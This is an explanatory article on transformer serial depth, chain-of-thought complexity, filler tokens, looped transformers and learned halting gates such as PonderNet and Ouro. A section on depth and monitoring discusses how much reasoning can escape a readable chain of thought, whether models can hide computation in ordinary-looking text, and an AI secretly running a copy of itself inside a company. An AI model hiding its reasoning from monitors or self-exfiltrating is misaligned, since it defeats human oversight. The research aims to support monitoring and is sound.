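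Some operations add depth but can't support much reasoning. Each of the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains two iterative normalisations, each about 100 steps deep, which add about 12,200 steps in total. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high depth as a flaw in their measure. Removing these operations shortens the longest path by 25%.

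### How architecture changes the depth

The number of serial steps varies little among standard transformers compared with how much a new architecture could change it. The table shows how the bounds on this number grow, ignoring constant factors. L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens, and K the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing text.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
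|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a transformer, an unreadable path can pass through each layer only once. A recurrent network also passes a vector from each token to the next within a layer, so a path can take up to T steps across tokens as well as L steps through layers. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so the path goes through the whole network again. If Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 of these latent reasoning steps, and nobody could read the vectors, the bound on unreadable serial steps would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

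A model with persistent memory could store vectors and retrieve them in later conversations. It might compute each new vector from earlier ones, so the number of serial steps can keep growing for as long as people use the model.

A network that processes tokens one at a time isn't necessarily deep. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally updates a hidden state token by token. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth of an equivalent parallel calculation grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, much as permutations can be multiplied in a tree instead of a chain. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

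Depth increases slowly as standard transformers get larger. In Sheffield and colleagues' data on open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, depth grows as the eighth root of compute. With compute increasing fivefold each year, depth would increase by 22% a year and double every three to four years. At that rate, matching the thousandfold increase from 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would take about 34 years.

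### Deciding what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether people can read an intermediate result. One is to test whether it helps them, or another model, answer questions about the computation. The other is to look at what training optimised it for. Written tokens do well by the second standard because models first learn to use them by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning optimises the text for getting the task right instead, and could make the text less readable if developers scale up this kind of training.

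The choice makes a large difference for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts 256 tokens at once and revises the whole draft up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the draft and, for each position, a vector that is a weighted mixture of the tokens it might put there. If the drafts and vectors are treated as unreadable, Engels and colleagues get a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are treated as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

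Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain hidden information by keeping only the eight most probable tokens in each mixture and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the others. Performance on maths, coding and science tests didn't fall. The high-probability tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, which supports treating the vectors as readable. However, the top eight also included many tokens with no clear meaning, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive.

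Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule and classify DiffusionGemma as deep. They count an output as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material humans can understand, and developers haven't since added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat that output as another kind of data. Unlike Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they also don't consider a model's reasoning readable when it uses weighted mixtures of tokens.

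An advantage of the stricter rule is that developers can apply it before training. But it doesn't account for how ordinary reinforcement learning changes the text. If a chain of thought gradually turned into gibberish, the measured depth would stay the same.

### Depth and monitoring

A low upper bound on serial steps is more informative than a high one. If a task needs a longer chain of operations than one forward pass allows, the model must either write out intermediate results or fail. A high bound shows only that more depth may be available, since the bound may be loose and the trained weights may use little of that depth. Measuring how much they use requires testing what models can do without writing out intermediate results.

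Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning as an example of a task that probably needs depth. Under standard conjectures, polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve the general problem of choosing the best actions when outcomes depend on chance. This result is about large problems and doesn't rule out such circuits making short plans.

Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying things an AI might do, such as secretly running a copy of itself inside a company, would require it to develop and repeatedly revise a strategy. If the model's opaque depth is low, some of that work has to appear in its chain of thought. They accept that other harmful acts need little serial reasoning. Neither paper estimates how many gates a dangerous plan would take, so developers can't yet use these figures to set a safe maximum depth.

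A model that has to write down its reasoning might still disguise it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text. Monitors may also be able to learn something from unwritten reasoning by examining the vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written and latent reasoning on maths and question answering, and finds that latent reasoning is not always harder to monitor, depending on the task and the monitor.

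Depth became a public issue in September 2026, when Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, meaning that it repeats some of its layers before producing a token. Critics worried that this would leave part of the model's reasoning out of its text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They add that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', though the cause is unclear.

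Pachocki's statement doesn't specify which points OpenAI treats as readable. For DiffusionGemma, the choice of readable points changed the depth by a factor of 26. Redwood Research, the organisation behind Sheffield and colleagues' paper, wants AI companies to show outside experts the unredacted results of experiments on how architecture affects monitoring. The experts would also run their own experiments and publish their findings without trade secrets, perhaps every six months.

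## How do extra tokens and repeated layers raise the limit?

Developers can give a model more computation without adding weights by letting it write intermediate text, adding blank tokens to its prompt, or building it to run some of its layers several times. Intermediate text and repeated layers allow longer chains of dependent operations, while blank tokens only allow more operations in parallel.

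### One more pass for every written token

In the earlier detective story, the model can get the murderer's name from layer 40 back to layer 5 by writing it down. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. With 50 layers and 100 written tokens, a chain of dependent steps can run through 5,000 layers. This works only if the tokens carry the results, so a model that writes a dot regardless of what it has computed sends nothing from layer 40 back to layer 5.

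Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. The encoding of each position contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. In their example, the inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the gates are x₃ = NOT x₁ and x₄ = x₂ AND x₃. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model proceeds as follows:

1. At position 2, the encoding specifies a NOT gate with x₁ as its input. Attention fetches x₁ = 0, the feed-forward network computes NOT 0, and the model writes 1.
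2. At position 3, which now holds that 1, the encoding specifies an AND gate with inputs x₂ and x₃. Attention fetches both values, and the model writes 1, the output of the circuit.

Each gate takes one pass, so a chain of 1,000 gates needs as many tokens as 1,000 gates side by side. The transformer can use constant-precision numbers, and its width needs to grow only with log n, which is enough to tell the gates apart.

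In this construction, each input length has its own circuit and therefore its own transformer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses a single transformer for all lengths. To multiply a list of permutations, this transformer reads the next permutation from the prompt on each pass, combines it with the previous product, and writes the result.

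They also simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape. To read the current symbol, it adds up the past moves to find the machine's position, then looks for the latest token from a step at that position, which contains the symbol now on the tape there. Simulating t steps of the machine therefore takes t tokens.

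### What different numbers of steps buy

A transformer that writes t tokens can therefore do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove an upper limit. A Turing machine can reproduce the whole process in roughly n² + t² steps, because each of the n + t passes compares its token with at most n + t others.

**Logarithmic steps** add almost nothing. Suppose the model reads a prompt of n tokens and writes log₂ n more, each a 0 or a 1. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it writes ten tokens, which gives 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of these chains at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that the transformer stays in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for this case is the larger class L, but they knew of no problem for which so few steps would help.

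**A linear number of steps**, proportional to n, is enough to recognise every regular language, including the word problem for five cups. With a quadratic number, the model can decide by ordinary search whether a path connects two points of a graph, even a directed one.

**Polynomial steps** give exactly the class P.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that the gains continue between these landmarks. For example, some problems take more than n steps but no more than n^1.01. The same holds for any larger reasonable number of steps and any small increase in its exponent. Unlike most results about TC0, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

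Their proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that n⁹ steps solve more problems than n steps. Suppose that n² steps solved nothing that n steps couldn't. Take any problem that the model can solve in n³ steps, and add about n^1.5 blanks to every input. The padded input has length N ≈ n^1.5, so n³ steps is about N² steps. By the assumption, a number of steps proportional to N is enough. The model can write the blanks itself, so it can solve the original problem in about n^1.5 steps, which is less than n². So n³ steps solve nothing that n² steps can't. Repeating the argument gives the same result for n⁴, n⁵ and so on up to n⁹, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

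Many short chains of thought can't always replace a long one. Mirtaheri and colleagues consider two separate paths of length L whose points have random names. The task is to find which of two endpoints shares a path with the starting point. They model a chain of thought as a procedure that looks up one point's neighbours at a time. Following the path takes L − 1 lookups and guarantees the answer, but a procedure with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time. For paths of length 100, these numbers are 99 and 49. A majority vote over many of the shorter attempts is also right only half the time. The lookup model simplifies what transformers do. However, on a related graph task, trained models, including a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, also needed many more chains to make up for slightly shorter ones.

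To test whether training finds suitable weights, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-cup problem. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing randomly among five cups. Networks that wrote the running products did well even with few layers. Training on a chain also provides more labels, so to check whether these explained the improvement, they trained other networks to predict the running products without feeding those products back in. These networks still failed, which suggests that the benefit came from rereading the results. The test was somewhat artificial because the researchers designed the chains by hand and measured how well the networks predicted each token of a correct chain.

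### Padding adds room but no layers

Because the content of padding tokens is fixed in advance, the model can process all of them in the same forward pass as the question. In the earlier example of a model with 50 layers and 10 billion parameters, adding 300 padding tokens to a 100-token question raises the total work from about 2 trillion to 8 trillion operations. The serial depth rises only from 3,600 to 3,700 by Sheffield and colleagues' formula, and a result still can't pass through more than 50 layers.

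The extra positions help with tasks that have many independent parts. On a 100-token prompt, attention compares at most 10,000 pairs of positions in each layer, but there are a million ordered triples. With enough padding, each triple can have its own position.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign a padding token to each gate and each wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers then simulate one level of the circuit. The first copies the values of earlier gates to the wires, and the second adds up the values arriving at each gate and computes its output. All gates on the same level are computed at the same time, whereas Li and colleagues' chain of thought computes them one by one. But the transformer can simulate at most half as many levels as it has layers.

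The proof that padding strictly increases the power of transformers assumes constant precision and a width that grows with log n. Without padding, circuits with at most about n^k gates can simulate these transformers, for some fixed k. But for every k, some problems in AC0 provably need larger circuits. With polynomially many padding tokens, a transformer can simulate these larger circuits and so solve every problem in AC0.

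This proof allows unrelated weights for every input length. If one simple program has to generate all the weights, London and Kanade prove a strict gain only for a fixed number of layers and only with more than polynomially many padding tokens. With logarithmic precision, nobody has proved a strict gain. Proving one would require showing that some problem in TC0 needs more computation than an unpadded transformer can do, and the known lower bounds on TC0 circuits are too weak to show that.

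London and Kanade prove that, for any number of layers, some deeper model can solve problems that a model with that many layers can't solve with any polynomial amount of padding. This result also assumes constant precision, but it doesn't rely on a conjecture.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in TC0. They cannot solve problems outside TC0, because a polynomially longer input still gives a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. The proof that they can solve every problem in TC0 uses logical formulas about positions in the text. For example, a formula might state that the same token appears at three different positions, i, j and k. In a text of n tokens, there are n³ ways to choose the positions, and each choice gets its own padding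 token, which fetches the three tokens and compares them. Attention then measures the proportion of choices that satisfy the formula, and the network checks whether it is above zero. Formulas that can also express "for most pairs of positions" describe exactly the problems in TC0, as Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990.

A formula with three variables needs a million padding tokens for a 100-token prompt, and one with four variables needs 100 million.

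Proofs about transformers often depend on details such as the type of attention, which makes it hard to know whether they apply to real models. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) find that most of these details stop mattering with polynomial padding, as long as each vector has enough bits to identify its position. Standard attention is then as powerful as the idealised kind theorists prefer, and greater width doesn't help. Precision and the number of layers still matter. Constant precision gives AC0 and logarithmic precision gives TC0, but precision beyond logarithmic adds no further power.

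### Repeated layers

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times. In the example model, 50 separate layers hold 10 billion parameters. Running a block of ten such layers five times also gives a path of 50 layers, but with only 2 billion parameters. This saves memory, but each token still takes 20 billion operations because every weight is used five times.

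If the number of loops grows with log n, the TC0 limit no longer applies. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such transformers, with polynomial padding, can solve exactly the problems in TC1, which is like TC0 except that the circuit's depth can grow with log n. These problems include multiplying permutations of five cups, evaluating true-or-false formulas and deciding whether two points of a graph are connected.

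More generally, (log n)^d loops give the class TC^d, whose circuits grow in depth at that rate. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, its square is 100 and its cube is 1,000. The TC^d classes together make up NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of log n. Finding the output of any given circuit probably takes more loops than any fixed power of log n, but a polynomially long chain of thought is enough.

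The proof builds on Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier construction for graph connectivity. A simple translation turns many other problems into connectivity questions. A padded transformer can do this translation in a fixed number of layers, then use its loops to answer the question. Combining these two steps lets the transformer do harder translations, which turn any problem in TC^d into evaluating a circuit with about (log n)^d levels. The loops then evaluate that circuit level by level.

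With padding, the earlier construction also no longer needs tokens to attend to later text. For a fixed number of layers, this takes n padding tokens per layer. Each group of n tokens attends to the group before it, so it can use information from the whole prompt. If layers are looped, the required padding also grows with the number of loops.

More loops can make up for low precision. Svete and colleagues show that with constant precision, (log n)^d loops give AC^d, which is like TC^d but without majority gates. Since AC^(d+1) contains TC^d, multiplying the number of loops by log n is enough to compensate.

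Looping layers is much faster than writing out steps when a task can be split into parts that run in parallel. To multiply 1,024 permutations, the chain of thought described above takes 1,024 sequential passes, while Merrill and Sabharwal's pairwise tree takes a single pass through 45 layers. But the number of loops has to increase with the length of the prompt, so either the designers must set a rule for this or the network must learn when to stop.

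### Experiments with padding

Early tests of padding were discouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly. London and Kanade report that performance dropped when Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's chain of thought with dots. But when Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the start with up to 50 pause tokens before its answers, it improved on question answering and maths. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, also found gains on simple mathematical tasks, but only after training that taught the model to divide the work into parallel parts.

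London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Without padding, an ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position attend to the whole string kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and adding one padding token per bit to an ordinary transformer did better still. The padded transformer learned to use the padding tokens to test whether the string had at least a certain number of 1s, such as five, and the results of these tests together determine the parity. No network beat chance unless training also supplied intermediate answers. The ordinary transformer without padding received a different kind of intermediate answer from the padded one, so the difference in their accuracy may not be due to padding alone.

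Some recent language models can use padding without special training, although London and Kanade concluded that models need it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and made it answer immediately with only a number. It got 45% right, and 51% when Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million.

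Dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers. Mentioning "extra space to process the problem" had little effect on its own. When Greenblatt promised filler but didn't supply it, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither.

Showing the problem five times also raised the score to 51%. This likely helped because a token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, while a token in a single copy can use only the text before it.

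The benefits vary between models and tasks. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%. GPT-4o gained nothing on either set of problems. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose to 68% when the prompt contained the problem ten times. Greenblatt notes that the competition problems also contain a lot of arithmetic, so the results don't show whether filler helps with anything else.

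Two later papers tested models whose weights are public. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy on adding two recalled facts from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which suggests that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K2.5, could also write its own filler. On the attempts where it did, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

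*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, with mixed results. On four-digit multiplication with ten worked examples, the model was 90.6% accurate without filler, and Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 percentage points. Lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy to almost zero because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. A change in score alone therefore doesn't show how much extra computation took place, since filler can also change the model's behaviour.

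### Why the gain fits the depth limit

Filler doesn't add layers to Opus 4.5, so every problem it solved with filler must have a solution that fits within its existing layers. Without filler, only a few positions have access to the whole question, and all the work that depends on the whole question has to happen at those positions. Adding 300 positions lets the model do more of that work in parallel.

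Padding can help even when the steps seem to depend on each other. Suppose a network has 30 layers and a problem has two steps that take 20 layers each. The steps don't fit one after the other. But if the first result must be a digit from 0 to 9, ten padding positions can work out the second step for each possible digit while another position computes the first. A later layer then picks the answer that matches the first result, so the calculation fits into little more than 20 layers. If the first result could be any whole number from 0 to 9,999, this method would take 10,000 padding positions. These experiments don't show whether models use this trick, but it illustrates Greenblatt's point that padding can help with very serial problems without removing the limit set by the number of layers.

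Written reasoning helped much more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems with 12,000 tokens for reasoning, but only 50% with filler numbers running up to 3,000. Written reasoning adds both serial passes and space to write intermediate steps, so the difference doesn't measure the value of depth alone.

The table assumes logarithmic precision, and n is the length of the prompt.

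| Method | Serial depth gained | Parallel room gained | Problems reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, about log n tokens | One pass through all layers per token | One position per token, available only once written | No more than TC0 |
| Chain of thought, about n tokens | Same | Same | All regular languages, including the five-cup problem |
| Chain of thought, polynomially many tokens | Same | Same | Exactly P |
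| Polynomial padding | No extra layers | One position per token, all available at once | Exactly TC0 |
| Polynomial padding and about log n loops | One pass through the repeated block per loop | From the padding only | Exactly TC1, including graph connectivity |
| Polynomial padding and about (log n)^d loops | Same | Same | Exactly TCd; all of NC as d increases |

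## Can a network learn how long to compute?

A looped transformer that always runs the same number of loops does as much work on the last word of "once upon a time" as on the last step of a proof. To vary the amount, designers can add a halting gate, a small learned component that reads the network's current state and determines whether to run another loop. They usually still set a maximum number of loops, but easy inputs can finish well below it.

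The gate needs a reason to stop. More steps usually mean fewer errors, so if training counts only errors, the network gains nothing by stopping early. The traditional solution is to put a price on time:

total loss = prediction error + price per step × number of steps.

Some researchers hope that such a penalty on computation time could also discourage deception. The designers wrote this preference for speed into the training objective, so a network learning to stop early under it is not evidence that ordinary training, which doesn't penalise computation time, favours fast algorithms.

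### The halting sum

Alex Graves proposed a way for recurrent networks to learn how long to compute in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and normally updates a state vector once per item. Graves's method lets it update the state several times before moving on to the next item. After each update, a halting unit converts the state into a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these numbers and moves on when the sum reaches 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant such as 0.01. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same rule to the layers of image-recognition networks.

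Suppose three updates produce the numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum is 0.8 after two updates and 1.2 after three, so the network stops after the third. Its output is an average of the three intermediate results, with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The last weight is 0.2 rather than 0.4 so that the weights sum to 1.

Graves defines the ponder cost as N + R, where N is the number of updates and R is the remainder, which gives 3.2 in this case. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ sets how heavily computation time is penalised.

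The ponder cost includes the remainder, R, because N is a whole number. A small change in the weights usually leaves N the same, so N alone doesn't show which way to adjust them. R changes smoothly. If the second halting number rises from 0.5 to 0.6, R falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Training to lower the ponder cost therefore raises the earlier halting numbers until their sum reaches the threshold one update sooner.

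At that point the cost jumps. If the second number is 0.68, the network makes three updates and the cost is 3.02. If it is 0.69, the network makes only two updates, but the remainder rises from 0.02 to 0.7, so the cost is 2.7. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) illustrates this discontinuity, which is awkward for a method that improves the weights in small steps.

Graves explains that without the penalty, the network tends to keep updating for as long as it can. He acknowledges that the choice of τ is rather arbitrary unless error and time can be measured in the same units, such as money.

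### A probability of stopping

The averaging in Graves's method means that a poor early result stays in the final output. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell avoid this in *PonderNet* (2021) by averaging the losses instead of the outputs. Their gate gives the probability λₙ that the network stops after step n if it has got that far. The overall probability of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

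For halting probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, this gives:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting probability λₙ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of reaching the step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of stopping there pₙ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected number of steps is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = (p₁ × error₁ + p₂ × error₂ + …) + β × KL(p, prior).

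KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The prior is a distribution of stopping times that the designers choose in advance. PonderNet uses a geometric distribution, in which a network that hasn't already stopped has the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 0.5 and the network can take at most three steps, the prior is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The gate in the table has this same distribution, so its penalty is zero.

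Suppose the errors after the three steps are 2, 1 and 0.5. The gate in the table has an expected error of 1.375. Lowering its first halting probability to 0.2 changes the stopping weights to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected error falls to 1, the expected number of steps rises to 2.2, and the divergence from the prior is 0.19. This slower gate has a lower training loss unless β is greater than about 1.95.

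The penalty discourages long computation, but it also discourages gates that always stop at the first step. During training, the network computes many steps whatever the gate outputs, so stopping early saves computation only once the finished model is in use.

Gates of this type can be hard to train. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tests one on binary addition and finds that the result depends on the order of the training data. After training, the gate often stops at nearly the same step for every input. It is also less accurate on unfamiliar inputs than a gate trained with reinforcement learning.

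### Skipping layers

An ordinary transformer can also stop early, since it can try to predict the next token from the vector at any layer. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) summarises CALM, a 2022 method that stops when confidence in the prediction is high enough, when the vector has almost stopped changing, or when a trained classifier indicates that it can stop. But if a token stops at layer 20, the layers above have no keys and values for it. Later tokens may need these, so the system has to compute them later or approximate them.

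In Mixture-of-Depths, a method from 2024, a learned router sends a fixed number of tokens through a block of layers and lets the rest skip it. The total work is then known in advance, but whether a token gets the extra computation depends on how the router ranks it against the other tokens.

Missing keys and values are easier to handle in looped models. Every loop uses the same layers, so a token's last keys and values can often be used in place of the ones it would have produced in later loops.

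### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025, runs each token through two layers, loops through the next four, and then uses two more to produce the prediction. With 32 loops, a token passes through 132 layers. The number of loops is random during training, so the same weights learn to produce usable results at different depths. Huginn has no halting gate and doesn't learn when to stop. Users can choose the number of loops themselves, or stop when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction (a divergence below 0.0005).

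Ouro does have a gate. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both normally run all their layers four times. The first stage of training used eight loops, but the researchers reduced the number to four because the loss became unstable.

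After each loop, a single linear layer turns each position's vector into a halting probability, and the stopping weights follow from PonderNet's formula. The last loop takes whatever probability is left. The main training objective for each token is

loss = (p₁ × error₁ + … + p₄ × error₄) − β × entropy(p).

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the loops. Zhu and colleagues explain that without the entropy term, the gate would learn to put nearly all the probability on the last loop. Later loops usually have lower errors, so training shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss and improve further, so training shifts still more probability to them.

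This is the same tendency that Graves described, and Ouro's main objective has no time penalty to counteract it. Rewarding an even spread is equivalent to using a prior that gives each number of loops, from one to four, the same probability. The term is also weak. For most of training β is 0.05, so spreading the probability evenly lowers the loss by only 0.07 compared with always using the same loop.

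The price comes in a second stage, where the researchers freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token, they calculate how much the latest loop reduced the error, and the gate learns to continue with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (improvement − 0.005))).

The target probability of continuing is 99% for an improvement of 0.1 and 50% for an improvement of 0.005, so the target favours continuing only when the improvement exceeds 0.005. If a loop brings no improvement, the target is still 44%, which only weakly favours stopping.

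In use, the model stops at the first step where the total stopping probability reaches a threshold q. In the three-step example, the totals are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the model stops after step 2 if q is 0.7 and after step 3 if q is 0.9. Users can therefore trade accuracy for speed by lowering q, without retraining the model.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models with a fixed number of loops on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The Thinking version had extra training on written reasoning.

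| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 74.6% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 39.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the second loop. The fourth adds about one point on MMLU, and on AIME the model did better with three loops than with four, though with only 30 problems this may be chance. Performance falls beyond the four loops used in most of the training, so more computation helps only within the range the model was trained on.

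Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller Ouro model matches standard models with 4 billion parameters on most tests. But with four loops, it does about as much computation per token as a model with more than 5 billion parameters.

Whether looping is better than the same number of separate layers seems to depend on the task. On modular arithmetic with up to 24 operations and no written steps, a model that looped three layers four times was 92.2% accurate on the longest expressions, compared with 34.8% for a model with twelve separate layers. But *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) trained looped and ordinary Mamba models on general text, and the ordinary ones predicted it better for the same amount of computation.

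### Do the gates recognise hard inputs?

A gate can cut the average number of loops without identifying easy inputs, since stopping at random could save just as many. We can conclude that the gate responds to difficulty only if the network is more accurate with it than with a fixed number of loops that uses the same average compute.

On MMLU, Ouro's gate reached about 64% accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops before the second stage of training, and 66% after it. Tossing a coin for each question to choose between two and three loops would also average 2.5 loops, and would get 63.6% based on the scores in the table above. So before the second stage, the gate was hardly better than a coin toss. An untrained rule, which stops when the vector changes little from one loop to the next, came within one or two points of the final gate.

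Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, investigated why learned gates do no better. They trained small transformers that looped a block of four layers up to six times, on modular arithmetic with up to ten operations. Some networks had a PonderNet-style gate. They trained others without a gate, giving each loop a fixed weight in the loss, starting with 0.3 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The gates' prior had the same weights. The table shows the average number of loops each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

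| Training | When the network stops | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | After the same number of loops for every input | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed weights | When its leading answer is far enough ahead | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| One-layer gate | When the gate says so | 2.8 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate | When the gate says so | 3.6 | Not reached |

The gates responded to difficulty by assigning later stops to expressions with more operations. But the networks with fixed weights reached 95% accuracy in fewer loops, without adapting to the input. Stopping these networks once their predictions were confident then cut the number of loops almost in half.

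Popescu and colleagues attribute the gates' poor results to their double role. The stopping probabilities determine when the network stops and, during training, how heavily each loop's error is weighted. A loop with a low stopping probability therefore gets little training and may never produce good answers. To test this explanation, the researchers froze trained networks and trained new gates on them. The new gates worked well on a network trained with fixed weights on the loops' errors, but were no better than the old gate on a network trained jointly with one. The gates could evidently learn when to stop, but joint training had left them with poor intermediate results to choose from.

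Gates did beat a fixed depth in one comparison. When training treated all six loops equally, the one-layer gate needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 98% accuracy, while a fixed depth needed all six. Stopping once the network was confident took fewer loops than the gate, 2.7 on average.

The results for Ouro itself are closer. Popescu and colleagues compared its gate with the best simple rule for each combination of six benchmarks and two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most accuracy differences were below one point.

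A fixed number of loops sometimes does as well as either method. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, one group measured a score of 82.8% for the smaller Ouro model with a confidence rule that averaged 2.98 loops. Zhu and colleagues reported 83.3% for the same model with exactly three loops. On the harder ARC-Challenge, the model scored 59.5% with the gate, which averaged 2.65 loops, and it scores about the same with three. The comparison is rough because it combines two groups' measurements, but it is reasonable because their scores at four loops differ by less than a point on both tests.

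### How the choice of threshold changes the winner

Every stopping rule has a threshold, and comparisons between rules depend on how researchers set it. Pagadala tested this on the smaller Ouro model, using a preregistered plan and a test set held back until the end. He compared the gate with a trained probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer will stay the same in all later loops.

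Under the looser of two rules for selecting a threshold, the threshold could lower accuracy on the development questions by at most one percentage point. The gate then saved 35.9% of the loops on the test set, and the probe saved 33.7%. Under the stricter rule, the drop also had to stay within one point after allowing for chance variation in the questions. The probe then saved more than the gate, 23.9% compared with 18.6%.

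The looser rule often chose thresholds that were too risky. On the test set, accuracy fell by more than one point in five of the six combinations of method and benchmark. The stricter rule kept every measured loss within one point, but the probe still lost more accuracy on average than the gate (0.39 points against 0.08), so part of the probe's advantage came from using more of the permitted loss.

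The savings under the stricter rule varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Share of loops saved | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 15.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Ouro's gate | 13.6% | 16.1% | 26.2% |
| Same number of loops for every question | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

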